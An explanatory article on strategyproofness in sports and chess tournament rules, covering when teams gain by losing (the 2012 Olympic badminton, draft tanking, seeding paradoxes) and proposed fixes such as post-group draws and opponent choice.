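# Strategyproofness in sports and chess tournaments: how the rules can be gamed and what research shows

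## What it means to game a tournament rule

In sports and chess, a tournament rule is the procedure that turns match results into a winner, a ranking, or a set of qualifying teams. A team usually does best by winning, but many rules in use allow situations in which a team gains by losing, or by winning by less than it could. Economists and operations researchers (who apply mathematics to practical planning problems) look for these situations, prove which rules prevent them, and propose fixes.

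One such situation arose in the last round of the 2007 Australian Football League season, when Melbourne and Carlton met on 2 September, each with four wins and seventeen losses. Richmond was already certain to finish last. In the league's draft, clubs took turns choosing young players, and clubs with very few wins received an extra early choice called a priority pick. Whichever side won this match would lose its claim to one. Because Carlton had also received a priority pick the year before, losing would give it the first choice in the whole draft. Carlton lost 139 to 108 and chose Matthew Kreuzer, the expected first pick. *When Sports Rules Go Awry* (Kendall and Lenten, 2016), a review of sporting rules with unforeseen results, describes a low-intensity match with very little defensive pressure and mentions reports of fans openly supporting the other side.

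Whether Carlton tried to lose is a separate question, which outsiders can rarely settle. The league charged Melbourne with bringing the game into disrepute over other matches from 2007 and 2009 because it lacked the evidence to charge the club with tanking, which means losing, or fielding a weakened team, to gain a later advantage. Researchers therefore mostly set motives aside and ask whether a rule ever makes losing the better choice, which they can work out from the regulations.

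### Strategyproof and monotone rules

A tournament rule is strategyproof if no team can gain, in any situation the rules allow, by deliberately performing worse. Many authors call this "incentive compatible". A rule fails the test if underperforming would help a team in even one possible set of results, however unlikely. In *The incentive (in)compatibility of group-based qualification systems*, the Hungarian operations researcher László Csató (2020) showed that the European qualifiers for the 2018 football World Cup failed it. If Bulgaria had beaten France 8–0 and Belarus had beaten the Netherlands 7–0 in the final rounds, Bulgaria would have done better to draw with Luxembourg than to beat it. Nobody expected such scores, and finding out how often the flaw would matter takes simulations or match data.

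The idea comes from the study of voting. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that every non-dictatorial voting rule with more than two candidates gives some voter, in some situation, a reason to vote insincerely. There is more hope of finding a tournament rule that can't be gamed, because a team can only pretend to be weaker than it is, whereas a voter can misstate a preference in any direction.

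Monotonicity is the narrower requirement that winning a match instead of losing it never lowers the team's own chance of the prize. Ding, Li and Wang (2026), in *How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules Resist Pairwise Manipulation?*, give the usual formal version. Suppose each pair of n teams plays once, and let T be the list of who beat whom. A rule r gives each team i a probability r_i(T) of winning the tournament. These probabilities add to one, and a rule without a lottery gives one team probability 1. Suppose i beats j in T, and let T′ be the same list except that i loses to j. The rule is monotone if r_i(T) ≥ r_i(T′) for every such pair of lists.

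This definition covers only wins and losses with a single prize at stake. A monotone rule may therefore still fail to be strategyproof, for instance if a team benefits from winning by two goals when it could have won by five, or if a lower place brings an advantage other than the title.

### The common formats

In a round robin every team plays every other team. If they meet once, n teams need n(n − 1)/2 matches, which is six for a group of four and 190 for a league of twenty. The largest European football leagues play the whole round twice. When there are many entrants, organisers sometimes schedule only some of these matches, which makes the round robin incomplete. *A probabilistic match classification model for low-scoring sports* (2026) describes the example of the Champions League, the main competition for European football clubs. Since the 2024/25 season it has opened with a single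 table of 36 teams in which each plays only eight matches.

In a knockout, the loser of each match is eliminated, and the bracket fixes who can meet whom on the way to the final. Organisers usually seed the bracket, placing entrants by rank to keep the strongest apart in the early rounds. With eight players, the standard seeding pairs 1 with 8, 4 with 5, 2 with 7 and 3 with 6, and the winners of the first two matches meet in one semi-final. If the favourites keep winning, 1 plays 4 and 2 plays 3 in the semi-finals, and then 1 plays 2 in the final. A high seed therefore faces weak opponents early on, so players have reason to care about whatever determines the seeding. Some brackets are unbalanced, so that the best-ranked entrants join late and need fewer wins. An ordinary knockout on its own gives nobody a reason to lose, since a beaten team can no longer win the title.

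Chess tournaments mostly use the Swiss system, which goes back to a tournament in Zürich in 1895. The organisers set a fixed number of rounds, fewer than a round robin would take, and eliminate nobody. They pair the first round from an existing ranking of the players. After that, they try to give each player an opponent with about the same number of points. A player's result therefore affects both their score and who they play next.

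Many large events combine these formats. Usually a group stage of several small round robins comes first, and the best teams in each group advance to a knockout. The 2026 football World Cup had 12 groups of four, and the top two of each group and the eight best third-placed teams advanced to a Round of 32 (*Match classification in the last round of four-team round-robin tournaments*, 2026). A third-placed team in such an event competes for a place with teams it has never played, so a complete ranking within each group is not enough to decide who advances.

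### Why a points table is safe

Suppose that a win earns α points, a draw β and a loss γ, with α > β > γ, and that the table ranks teams by total points. If team i turns a loss to team j into a win, i's total rises by α − γ, j's falls by the same amount, and no other total changes. Every team that was level with i or behind it is now strictly behind, so i's place cannot get worse under any tie-break rule. The same is true when a loss becomes a draw or a draw becomes a win, and it holds whatever the results of the remaining matches. If goal difference separates teams level on points, scoring an extra goal cannot hurt i either, because it raises i's goal difference, lowers j's and changes no other team's.

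There is a deeper reason for liking the simple count. For round robins without draws, the economist Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1980 that ranking teams by their number of wins is the only method that meets three conditions at once, as Devriesere, Csató and Goossens (2025), in *Tournament design*, recount:

- Anonymity: the ranking does not depend on who the teams are, only on their results.
- Positive responsiveness: winning helps. A team that was level with another, or ahead of it, must stand strictly ahead once it has turned a loss into a win.
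- Autonomous relative ranking: a match between two other teams has no influence on which of i and j ranks higher.

Positive responsiveness is monotonicity applied to places in the ranking. It has to be strict, because otherwise a method that ranked everybody equal would satisfy all the conditions. Anonymity forces some ties. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the set of results unchanged, so an anonymous method must rank all three equal.

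In 1985 Henriet extended the result to tournaments with draws, each worth half a win. Devriesere and colleagues know of no comparable foundation for football's system of three points for a win and one for a draw, though it is monotone by the arithmetic above.

Rubinstein's theorem concerns complete round robins, and his third condition, which other authors call independence of irrelevant matches, is hard to keep in other formats. *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons* (2016) and *Coronavirus and sports leagues* (2020) consider it alongside self-consistency, which requires that a team not rank below another if its results are at least as good against opponents at least as strong. No ranking method can satisfy both conditions when teams have not all played the same opponents. The 2020 paper, which covers leagues cut short by the pandemic, gives up independence. That seems right,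 because a table that ignores the strength of opponents is plainly unfair to teams with harder schedules. But without independence, a team in a Swiss tournament or an incomplete round robin may have a stake in matches it does not play.

### Where losing starts to pay

In practice, the problem usually comes from what organisers attach to the table, and seldom from the table itself. When places in the table decide how competitors enter another stage or competition, finishing higher does not always give them a better route.

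A team can sometimes gain by losing a match if the loss gives it an easier next opponent. Suppose a team is sure to advance and has one group match left. If it finishes first, it will meet a side it beats 40% of the time, and if it finishes second, a side it beats 60% of the time. Losing to finish second raises its chance of surviving the next round by half, even though the group table works as intended. Four badminton pairs were disqualified from the 2012 Olympics after trying to lose group matches for roughly this reason.

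A second route to the same prize can also weaken a player's incentive to win. Players who lose in the last qualifying round of a tennis tournament may still enter the main draw as "lucky losers" when somebody withdraws, and until 2005 Wimbledon gave the first vacancy to the highest-ranked of them. That year the highest-ranked player left in qualifying, Justin Gimelstob, had a bad back and planned to pull out of his last qualifying match. Officials suggested that he play at least one game, since a withdrawal from the main draw was almost certain. He took Andre Agassi's place and reached the third round. The rule did not reward losing, because winning would also have got him in, but it left him almost no reason to compete. Since 2006 the Grand Slam tournaments have drawn lots among the four highest-ranked losers, so if there is only one vacancy, the highest-ranked loser has a 25% chance of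 getting it instead of a guarantee.

Draft picks, as in the Carlton match, are the clearest example of a reward for losing, because the league deliberately favors teams that finish lower.

Csató (2022), in *How to design a multi-stage tournament when some results are carried over?*, sorted Kendall and Lenten's collected cases into three situations in which a team might prefer to lose. In the first, losing brings an advantage in the next season, as with the draft. In the second, a team can accept a lower place and may thereby avoid a favourite at a later stage. In the third, a team is strictly better off losing because the tournament design is faulty.

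The standard example of a faulty design is a football match between Barbados and Grenada in January 1994, in the qualifiers for the Caribbean Cup. Barbados had to win by two goals to go through. No match could end level, and the first goal in extra time would win the match and count double. Barbados led 2–0 until Grenada scored in the 83rd minute. The Barbadians then deliberately put the ball into their own net, because at 2–2 they would have another thirty minutes in which a single goal would give them the margin they needed. Grenada tried to score at either end, since a 3–2 defeat would also have sent it through, and Barbados spent the last minutes defending both goals. Barbados won in the 94th minute. FIFA punished nobody, and the rule never came back. An earlier version of *On the design of multi-stage tournaments when some results are carried over* (Csató, 2019) also describes a basketball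 game at the 2014 Asian Games, in which a Philippine player shot at his own basket to force overtime against Kazakhstan. Basketball's rules already disallowed a deliberate basket of that kind.

Csató regards the faulty design as the most serious of the three. Drafts help weak teams on purpose, he argues, and a team that tries to get an easier opponent gains only in expectation. He therefore uses "strategy-proof" only for rules under which a weaker performance can never bring a guaranteed benefit. Devriesere and colleagues use it more broadly, for rules under which every participant has an incentive to make full effort in any possible scenario. The broader use seems better, since the badminton pairs were expelled for gambling on an easier opponent, and drafts raise the problem every season. *Reducing the Incentive to Tank* (Benesh, March 2026) proposes another way to order draft picks, by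 the number of wins a team collects after its elimination.

Still, a gamble is different from a certain gain. A team that loses on purpose to get a weaker opponent may then lose to that opponent, and will have given up a win for nothing. When the gain is certain, no later result can make the team regret its choice. Barbados is a less clear example of a certain gain than its fame suggests, because the own goal gave it only a chance in extra time. Poland's match against Russia at the 2014 European handball championship is a better example, because winning by more than three goals could not have helped Poland and might have lost it two points in the next stage.

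A team may game the rules alone or with its opponent. Sometimes one result suits both sides. In 1982, a 1–0 win for West Germany over Austria sent both teams to the next stage of the World Cup and eliminated Algeria, so after the goal neither had any reason to attack. Kendall and Lenten class this as tacit collusion, which does not require the teams to speak to each other. Two teams may also act as partners, with one deliberately losing the match to raise the chance that either of them wins the title. Monotonicity does not prevent this, because it compares only a team's own chance after a win with its own chance after a loss. Ding and colleagues therefore measure separately how much a colluding pair can gain.

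### Fixing for money

A player who loses for a bribe, or to win a bet, is also losing on purpose, but the reason comes from outside the tournament. Under a strategyproof rule, a team never expects to do better by losing a match than by winning it. A bribe larger than what the team expects to gain by winning still makes losing worthwhile, and no tournament rule can limit the size of a bribe. Gamblers can also bet on details that don't affect the ranking, such as a double fault in a particular game. The remedies are police work, monitoring of betting markets, and bans.

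The rule partly affects the price of a bribe. When a match can no longer change what a team will receive, V is zero and a small bribe is enough. The lucky-loser rule raised this worry, since a player already sure of a place in the main draw might sell the match to an opponent who still needed to win it.

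## Losing a group match to meet a weaker opponent

A group stage eliminates the weaker teams and places the rest in the knockout bracket. Finishing first is meant to be an advantage, because the group winner then plays a runner-up from another group, which should be a weaker team. But a strong team can have a bad day and finish second. If the organisers have published the bracket in advance, teams still playing in other groups can work out which place keeps them away from that team, and it may be second place.

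### The Olympic badminton of 2012

Badminton had been a plain knockout at every Olympics since its debut. For London in 2012 the organisers added a group stage. In the women's doubles, sixteen pairs formed four groups of four, and the top two in each group went on to the quarter-finals. The bracket was public before play began:

- In one half, the winner of Group A met the runner-up of Group C, and the winner of Group B met the runner-up of Group D.
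- In the other half, the winner of Group C met the runner-up of Group A, and the winner of Group D met the runner-up of Group B.

On the morning of 31 July, the last day of group matches, the Danes Kamilla Rytter Juhl and Christinna Pedersen beat Tian Qing and Zhao Yunlei of China, the second-ranked pair in the world, 22–20, 21–12. Three pairs in Group D finished with two wins each, and the tie-breaks put the Danes first and Tian and Zhao second. Tian and Zhao therefore went into the same half of the draw as the winner of Group A.

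Group A finished that evening. Wang Xiaoli and Yu Yang, also of China, and the South Koreans Jung Kyung-eun and Kim Ha-na had each won their first two matches, so both pairs had already qualified for the quarter-finals and their match would decide only which of them finished first. The winner could expect to meet Tian and Zhao in the semi-final, while the loser could not meet them before the final.

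For a rough estimate of the advantage, suppose Tian and Zhao win any match with probability 0.7 and all other matches are even. A pair in the opposite half reaches the final 25% of the time. A pair in their half wins its quarter-final half the time and its semi-final with probability 0.36 (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5, since Tian and Zhao may already have lost), so it reaches the final 18% of the time. The chance of gold differs much less, at 10.1% in the opposite half and 9.0% in theirs, because anyone who wants gold will probably have to beat the favourites at some stage. Losing the group match therefore mainly raised the chance of silver, but it also slightly raised the chance of gold, which is enough to violate monotonicity. Ding and colleagues cite the affair as an example of how a format's incentives can conflict with monotonicity.

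The Chinese pair had a further reason to lose, because two pairs from one country cannot take gold and silver if they are in the same half of the draw. Rin gives this explanation in *Round Robin, a cycle of controversies?*, an article for the badminton site Badzine. The motive is the national team's as much as the players', and a model in which each pair cares only about its own medal leaves it out.

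Both pairs tried to lose, serving into the net and hitting routine shots long. No rally in the first game lasted more than four shots, and the crowd booed. Wang and Yu lost 21–14, 21–11.

Group C's last match followed, between Ha Jung-eun and Kim Min-jung of South Korea and Greysia Polii and Meiliana Jauhari of Indonesia. Both pairs were again unbeaten and certain to advance. The winner would now meet Wang and Yu in the quarter-final, and Yu was a reigning Olympic champion, though with a different partner. The loser would meet Jung and Kim Ha-na, then probably the other Chinese pair, Tian and Zhao, in the semi-final, so losing was less obviously a good idea here. These two pairs also played to lose. The referee, Torsten Berg, showed a black card to disqualify them but withdrew it after the coaches protested, and the Koreans won in three games.

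The South Korean head coach, Sung Han-kook, said that his pairs had copied the Chinese to avoid meeting each other in the knockout. But losing was a poor way to do that, because the two Korean pairs would have stayed apart until the final if both had won their groups. Once the first pair had won, a loss by the second would have brought them together in the quarter-final. The Koreans more likely wanted to avoid the Chinese pairs.

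On 1 August the Badminton World Federation found all eight players guilty of "not using one's best efforts to win a match" and of conduct harmful to the sport, and expelled them. The other pairs from their groups took their places. As a result, Alexandra Bruce and Michelle Li of Canada, who had lost all three group matches without winning a game, played for the bronze medal. Tian and Zhao won the gold.

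Many commentators took the players' side, since the players were trying to win the tournament and athletes routinely save their strength in early matches. *Bad(minton) by Design* (Harvard Business Review, 2012) notes that officials punished strategy across a tournament, while spectators applaud it within a match, as when a runner sets a deliberately slow pace. The federation's charge was accurate about the individual matches, but the federation had chosen a format in which trying to win those matches worked against the players' chances of a medal, and it had reason to know better. At the 2008 Thomas Cup, the men's world team championship, South Korea had put singles players into doubles matches and doubles players into singles matches, apparently to finish low in its group and avoid China until the final. The federation found no evidence that the players themselves had thrown matches, but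 it ruled that in later group competitions the draw for the knockout would take place after the group stage. According to Rin, the Olympic doubles went ahead without this rule.

### Other cases, and how often the chance arises

Football had a similar scandal in 1998 at the Tiger Cup, the South-East Asian championship. Thailand and Indonesia had both already reached the semi-finals when they met in their last group match. The group winner would have to travel to another city to play Vietnam, the hosts, while the runner-up would stay and play Singapore. In injury time the Indonesian defender Mursyid Effendi deliberately scored an own goal, and Indonesia lost 3–2. FIFA fined both teams and banned Effendi from international football for life.

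Usually a team has an incentive to lose, but there is no clear evidence, such as a deliberate own goal, that it acted on it. When England played Belgium in the last round of their group at the 2018 World Cup, the winner could expect to face Brazil in the quarter-final and France in the semi-final, while the loser could expect Sweden and Croatia. England lost. Both teams may have been trying to win, but they had no way to prove it. Csató (2024), in *Mitigating the risk of tanking in multi-stage tournaments*, regards this as harmful in itself, because rivals and spectators can suspect a team that benefits from losing, whatever actually happened.

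Csató also estimated how often such a chance comes up. At the 2022 World Cup, FIFA paired the eight groups, A with B, C with D and so on, and the winner of each group played the runner-up of the paired group. The last two matches in a group kick off at the same time under FIFA's rules, but the two groups in a pair finished at different times. Teams in the later group therefore knew which opponent they would face if they finished first or second.

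Csató simulated the tournament by drawing the goals in each match from a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counting events. The averages depended on the teams' Elo ratings, which measure strength from past results. Other researchers had already fitted this model to 192 World Cup matches from 1998 to 2018. Whenever the winner of the earlier group had a lower rating than its runner-up, Csató checked whether the winner of the later group could have dropped to second by conceding one to five extra goals in its last match. The probability of this averaged about 25% per pair of groups, or roughly one case per World Cup.

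That number includes many opportunities in which the two possible opponents were almost equally strong, and hardly anyone would risk a scandal to choose between them. The calculation also assumes that the team knows more than it would, since the other match in its group is still going on. But it may also miss some opportunities because it looks only one round ahead, while the pairs in London's Group A were thinking about a semi-final. Csató partly accounts for opponents of similar strength by weighting each case. He divides the difference in ratings by 100 and then by the number of goals the team would have to concede. An opponent weaker by 100 points counts as 1 if the team has to concede one goal, and as one half if it has to concede two.

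Csató then tried changing the order of the group matches and the group labels, which determine when each group finishes. Neither change lowered the 25% by more than three percentage points, whereas earlier work had found that match order matters a good deal for collusion within a group. He concludes that organisers would have to change the format itself.

### Why two qualifiers cause the trouble

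*Can strategizing in round-robin subtournaments be avoided?* (Pauly, 2014) takes the badminton at the London Olympics as its starting point. It models competitions such as the football World Cup, in which teams play round robins and the top two in each go through. Manipulation here means that a team loses a match on purpose to improve its chances of winning the whole competition. Pauly proved that, under a number of reasonable side-constraints, no such competition can be strategyproof, which helps to explain why milder repairs achieve so little.

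A theorem of this kind needs side-constraints, because some absurd designs are impossible to manipulate. If the organisers award the trophy to the same team every year whatever the results, no team gains by losing. The constraints exclude designs that nobody would accept.

For part of the proof, Pauly turned the tournament designs and the criteria into formulas and had a computer check which designs met the criteria. His university, the University of Groningen, described this in a news article, *Losing at the World Cup could be an advantage* (2014), which uses that summer's World Cup as its example. If Brazil finished second in its group, both Chile and the Netherlands would have a reason to lose the match between them.

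*Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg, 2016) summarises the theorem as showing that the fault lies in the group stage, and that no change to the second phase can make the tournament strategyproof. The badminton pairs were reacting to the bracket, which the organisers could have drawn up differently, but a new bracket would not be enough because a team can also use a defeat to decide which other team advances with it.

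This can happen in a group of three. Suppose X, Y and Z play one another, the top two meet in a final, and goal difference separates teams with the same number of wins. X has beaten Y 3–0, Y has beaten Z 1–0, and X now plays Z.

If X beats Z, X finishes first and Y second, and the two meet again in the final. If X loses 1–0 to Z, each team has one win. X has a goal difference of +2, Z has 0 and Y has −2, so X still finishes first but Z is now second. Suppose X would beat Y in a final half the time and Z 80% of the time. By losing, X raises its chance of the title from 50% to 80%. The gain comes from eliminating Y, the stronger of its two rivals, since X finishes first either way, saves almost no energy by losing, and has no bracket to exploit.

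Vong (2017), in *Strategic manipulation in tournament games*, studied how to prevent this in tournaments with several stages. In each stage, the players form groups and meet in pairs, and the higher-ranked players in every group qualify for the next stage. Vong requires that full effort by everybody be an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by easing off while the others keep trying, and that nobody be able to manipulate the ranking of those who qualify. He proved that both requirements hold if only the top-ranked player qualifies from each group, but that they can fail if more than one does.

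A single qualifier per group is enough to remove the incentive to lose. Only first place matters, and a win never lowers a team's place in a points table. Because no other team from the group advances, a team can't influence which rival joins it in the bracket, and it can't enter the bracket by finishing second.

Vong shows that a player may do best by making no effort in some match even when effort is no burden, as X does above. He adds that the burden of effort and differences in prizes may matter little to how hard players try, so organisers should not count on a larger reward for winning the group to motivate them. The theorem does not show how often players would have a reason to lose. Vong called for a way to measure this, so that organisers could weigh it against other aims, and Csató's simulation provides one.

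### Losing to save effort

Effort does cost something in real sport, and that opens another way in which two prizes can make losing attractive. Sela, Krumer and Megidish (2020), in *Strategic Manipulations in Round-Robin Tournaments*, analysed a group with no later stage, so that there is no bracket to exploit and no future opponent to avoid. Four equally strong players meet once each. The two with the most wins receive a prize worth ½, and if more than two share the highest number of wins, a lottery decides among them. Each match is an "all-pay contest". Both players choose how much effort to spend, the one who spends more wins, and both bear the cost of what they spent. The matches take place one after another:

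| Round | First match | Second match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 v 2 | 3 v 4 |
| 2 | 1 v 3 | 2 v 4 |
| 3 | 1 v 4 | 2 v 3 |

Suppose players 1 and 3 win in the first round and meet each other next. Working backwards from the last match shows that player 1 does better by losing.

If player 1 wins, it has two wins and player 3 has one. Player 4 can still win a prize, beats player 2, and needs to beat player 1 in the third round. It tries hard and wins that match with probability 5/7. In that case, player 3 beats player 2, three players have two wins each, and player 1 has a two-thirds chance of a prize in the lottery. After subtracting the cost of effort, player 1's expected payoff is 1/3.

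If player 1 loses, player 3 has two wins. Player 2 now beats player 4, because player 4 could expect only an even match with player 1 next, and the effort of that match would cancel out any gain. After two defeats, player 4 gives up, so player 1 wins their third-round match with almost no effort and finishes with two wins. In the last match, player 2 beats player 3 with probability 3/4, which leaves three players tied and leads to a lottery. Otherwise, player 1 wins a prize outright. Player 1's expected payoff is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, which is more than 1/3.

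On the same figures, player 1's chance of a prize is 2/7 + 5/7 × 2/3 = 16/21, or about 76%, if it beats player 3, and exactly 75% if it loses. So losing slightly lowers player 1's chance of a prize but gives it a rest in the third round. A player who cared only about qualifying would try to win. The manipulation that Sela and colleagues found therefore differs from Vong's, although both appear when a group has two prizes. In an earlier study, the same economists looked at four players competing for one prize and found no situation in which anyone wanted to lose. One win is never enough to secure a single prize, so no player can safely relax after the first round.

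It is hard to say how much of this applies to real groups. The model assumes that the players are identical and know it, and the margin is 1/24 of a unit when a prize is worth half a unit. The all-pay model does have a respectable record elsewhere, having correctly identified the more likely winner in six of seven cases in Olympic wrestling groups of three. But nobody has caught a footballer losing a second group match for this reason, and coaches can save energy more simply by resting players once the team has qualified.

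Sela and colleagues suggest adjusting the schedule to the results, so that the two first-round winners play each other after the two losers do. The result of the winners' match then cannot influence the losers' match. This requires little more than a flexible timetable, but it does not remove the incentive to lose in order to meet a weaker opponent in a later stage.

### Drawing the knockout after the groups

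The obvious answer to the London scandal is to finish all four groups at the same time, so that pairs don't know who will meet whom. Group D had finished by the afternoon, several hours before Wang and Yu went on court, and without news of the upset there neither pair would have had a reason to lose. Broadcasters dislike simultaneous matches because viewers can follow only one at a time. Even then, a team may have a good idea of where a favourite will finish.

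A draw after the group stage is a stronger measure, and the federation adopted one for the 2016 Olympics. Group winners kept fixed places in the bracket, and officials drew lots to decide which runner-up each would face. A pair can still have a reason to lose under this rule. If it had applied in 2012, Tian and Zhao would have entered the draw as runners-up. The winners of Group A would have had at least a one-in-four chance of meeting them in the quarter-final, while the Group A runners-up could not have met them then, because runners-up play only group winners in that round.

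The table below gives a rough idea of the size of the effect, assuming as before that the favourites win 70% of their matches and all other pairs are equally strong. It shows a qualified pair's chance of winning the title when the favourites have finished second in another group. In the second, fourth and fifth rows, the semi-final pairings are also random.

| How the quarter-finals come about | If the pair wins its group | If it finishes second |
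|---|---|---|
| Bracket of 2012, for a pair in Group A | 9.0% | 10.1% |
| Group winners drawn against runners-up | 9.2% | 9.7% |
| All eight drawn freely | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Group winners choose, and the pair is not last to choose | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| Group winners choose, and the pair is last to choose | 7.5% | 9.7% |

The table overstates the benefit of losing because it treats the other runners-up as equal in strength to the group winners. In practice they tend to be weaker, so finishing first is worth somewhat more in every row except the third. Even so, the draw against runners-up only roughly halves the gain from losing.

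Harvard Business Review preferred a free draw of all eight pairs. First and second place then lead to the same prospects, so pairs that have already qualified can't get a better opponent by losing, but they also have no reason to win. For a match between two such pairs, the magazine suggested either cancelling it or letting its result stand as the quarter-final if the draw paired them again, which has a probability of 1/7. Spectators would probably not enjoy a match that is so unlikely to count. A free draw also means that the two best pairs may meet in the quarter-finals, and that a pair gets nothing for winning its group.

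None of these draws prevents X's manoeuvre. Suppose a pair is in the same group as the favourites and can eliminate them by losing to a weaker pair. With the favourites gone and all the others equal, each of the eight pairs has a 12.5% chance of the title, against 9% or 10% with the favourites still in. That gain is larger than any in the table, but the opportunity is much rarer. The pair must be sure of qualifying even if it loses, and its last match must be against the opponent that could overtake the favourites.

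### Letting the winners choose

Another remedy, proposed by Slate in the week of the scandal, was to let group winners pick their quarter-final opponents in an order decided by lot. A pair that won its group could then turn down Tian and Zhao. In *Choose your opponent* (2022), the mathematician Julien Guyon worked out a general version in which results decide the order of choosing.

After the group stage, all qualified teams receive an overall rank. The group winners come first, ordered by points, then goal difference and so on, and the runners-up follow in the same way. The top-ranked team chooses its opponent, then the next team that is still free chooses, until every team has an opponent. In the "full choice" version, a team may pick any opponent. The "restricted" version lets it pick only from the lower half, so a good group performance also protects a team from being chosen. Organisers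 can repeat the procedure in every knockout round, using either the original ranks or ranks updated with the knockout results.

Guyon lets teams choose their opponents instead of using the ranks to fill the standard seeded bracket, with first against last. Teams sometimes finish far below their real strength, which makes the seeded pairings unreliable. At the 2016 European football championship, the standard bracket would have matched Germany, ranked second after the groups, with fifteenth-ranked Portugal, who went on to win the tournament. If Germany had chosen its own opponent, it could have avoided Portugal despite Portugal's low rank. Allen Schwenk also proved in 2000 that the standard bracket can favour a lower seed.

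Several leagues have let teams choose their opponents. In the Austrian ice hockey league, the top three have picked their play-off opponents from the teams in fifth to eighth place since the 2012–13 season. The Vienna Capitals, who finished first in 2016–17, chose the fifth-placed team over the three that had finished below it. English rugby league let a club choose its semi-final opponent from 2009 to 2014, under a rule called "Club Call". No major football tournament has tried this. It is unclear how well competitors choose. Devriesere and colleagues report a study of cross-country ski sprints, which have a similar rule, in which the athletes seemed to choose badly.

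Hall and Liu (2024), in *Opponent choice in tournaments*, studied a rule that lets higher-ranked players choose their opponents in every round, using data from 2,215 men's professional tennis tournaments played between 1991 and 2017. According to Devriesere and colleagues, Hall and Liu found that the rule can make it more likely that the strongest player wins and that the two strongest meet in the final, and can reduce deliberate losing. Players in those tournaments did not choose their opponents, so these gains are calculated rather than observed.

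Guyon believes that his format makes deliberate losing irrelevant in practice. He argues that an extra point or goal can only give a team more opponents to choose from, and that a team would want to lose only if the probabilities of winning were extreme and unrealistic. He is surely right about the pairs in London's Group A. The winners of their match would have had three wins out of three and been among the first to choose an opponent, so they would have avoided Tian and Zhao.

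The argument is weaker for the group winner who chooses last, because it gets the fallen favourite that nobody else picked. In the table's last row, this pair has a 7.5% chance of the title, but would have 9.7% if it dropped to second and let a group winner pick it. Those probabilities are not extreme. A team on course to win the last group to finish, but with a poor record, would have the same reason to lose as Wang and Yu if it could see the favourite still among the runners-up. A large win might lift it above another group winner so that it no longer chose last, and second place loses its appeal if the runners-up are much weaker than the winners. Even so, the case seems ordinary enough to deserve a simulation like Csató's before anyone calls the problem solved.

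A top team could still deliberately lose to a weak one to help it advance at the expense of a stronger rival. Slate conceded this but thought it forgivable because at least only one side would be trying to lose. A team with nothing left to play for could also lose by a large score to raise its opponent in the overall ranking.

Letting teams choose their opponents also causes practical problems. Teams and supporters learn late where and against whom they will play, which is awkward in a tournament spread over a whole country. World Cup groups finish on different days, so a team that played early might choose one that has only just played, and the organisers would have to add rest days or restrict the choice. The last groups to play know which result will earn a good rank. An easy group also becomes more valuable, because the procedure compares group winners with one another. Csató considers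 the format powerful against tanking but thinks smaller changes are more likely to be adopted at the World Cup. He also mentions a more modest idea from Stronka, in which the winners of two neighbouring groups play each other if both agree. In Stronka's simulations, this substantially reduced the temptation to lose.

### One qualifier per group

The remaining option is to let only the group winners advance, as Vong's theorem requires. The 2012 Olympic badminton singles, played in the same week as the doubles, used this rule with sixteen groups of two or three players, so a singles player who lost a group match on purpose would have risked elimination.

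Letting just one team qualify from each group is the only repair on the list that deals with both a team's choice of its next opponent and its choice of who qualifies alongside it, but it does not give every team a reason to try. Vong requires full effort to be an equilibrium, which it can be even for a team that is indifferent to the result because it has already won its group or can no longer win it. The rule therefore produces more matches with nothing at stake, which is Guyon's main objection to it.

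The other difficulty is that, with 32 teams in eight groups of four, taking only one qualifier from each group leaves eight teams and removes a round of the knockout. To keep a round of sixteen, the organisers would need sixteen groups of two, each of which would in effect be a knockout match.

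## Seeding by past results

Organisers draw the groups before a tournament starts, so they judge the entrants by earlier results. In football they usually rank the teams by a coefficient, a number that adds up results over several seasons, and sort them into pots. Each group then receives one team from each pot. Teams in the same pot cannot meet in the group stage, so a team in a higher pot faces weaker opponents on average.

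Until 2024 the Champions League began with eight groups of four clubs, which UEFA, the governing body of European football, filled from four pots of eight. The first pot held the titleholders and the champions of leading leagues. UEFA assigned the other clubs to pots by coefficient, the number of points a club had collected in European competitions over the previous five years, with a minimum that depended on its country's record. In *The UEFA Champions League seeding is not strategy-proof since the 2015/16 season*, Csató (2019) traced a flaw specific to the first pot to the way UEFA filled vacant places.

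A club cannot raise its coefficient by losing. But its pot also depends on the coefficients of the other qualifying clubs, and it may have some influence over which clubs qualify.

### A better result and a worse pot

Csató (2022), in *A paradox of tournament seeding*, modelled a round-robin qualifying tournament, such as a national league, in which several top teams advance to the next stage. Each team has a fixed coefficient, and its seeding in the next stage depends on how many of the other qualified teams have a higher one. A team therefore wants first to qualify, and then for the other qualifiers to have lower coefficients than its own. Once its own place is secure, it may be able to achieve this by losing to a lower-coefficient opponent, which helps that opponent qualify.

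In an invented example, five teams play each other once, with three points for a win, and the top two qualify. Only the match between A and C can still affect who qualifies, because B has finished its matches and the other two teams are too far behind.

| Team | Coefficient | Points now | If A beats C | If C beats A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| B | 70 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 15 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

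Team A finishes first either way. Six teams with coefficients of 90, 60, 50, 30, 20 and 10 have qualified from elsewhere. The four teams with the highest coefficients among the eight form the first pot, and each of them plays a team from the second.

If A wins, B qualifies and A has the fifth-highest coefficient. A goes into the second pot and draws an opponent with a coefficient of 90, 70, 60 or 50, an average of 67.5. If A loses, C qualifies instead and A moves up to fourth. Its opponent then has a coefficient of 30, 20, 15 or 10, an average of 18.75.

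Csató found the same pattern in the qualifiers for the 2018 World Cup. On 5 September 2017 Uruguay won 2–1 in Paraguay and went on to finish second in South America. If Uruguay had lost 2–1, it would still have finished second, but Paraguay would have taken fifth place and a play-off against New Zealand, and Peru would have missed out. In the FIFA ranking that determined the pots, Peru was 10th, Uruguay 17th, Paraguay 34th and New Zealand 122nd. If Wales and Italy had also qualified, which would have taken only a couple of different results in Europe, Uruguay would have been in the third pot after its win but in the second after a defeat.

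Seven teams from the second pot reached the knockout stage of that World Cup, compared with two from the third. That gap overstates the benefit of being in the second pot, because the teams in it were also better. In the 2020/21 Europa League, UEFA's second-tier club competition, six teams advanced from the second pot and six from the third.

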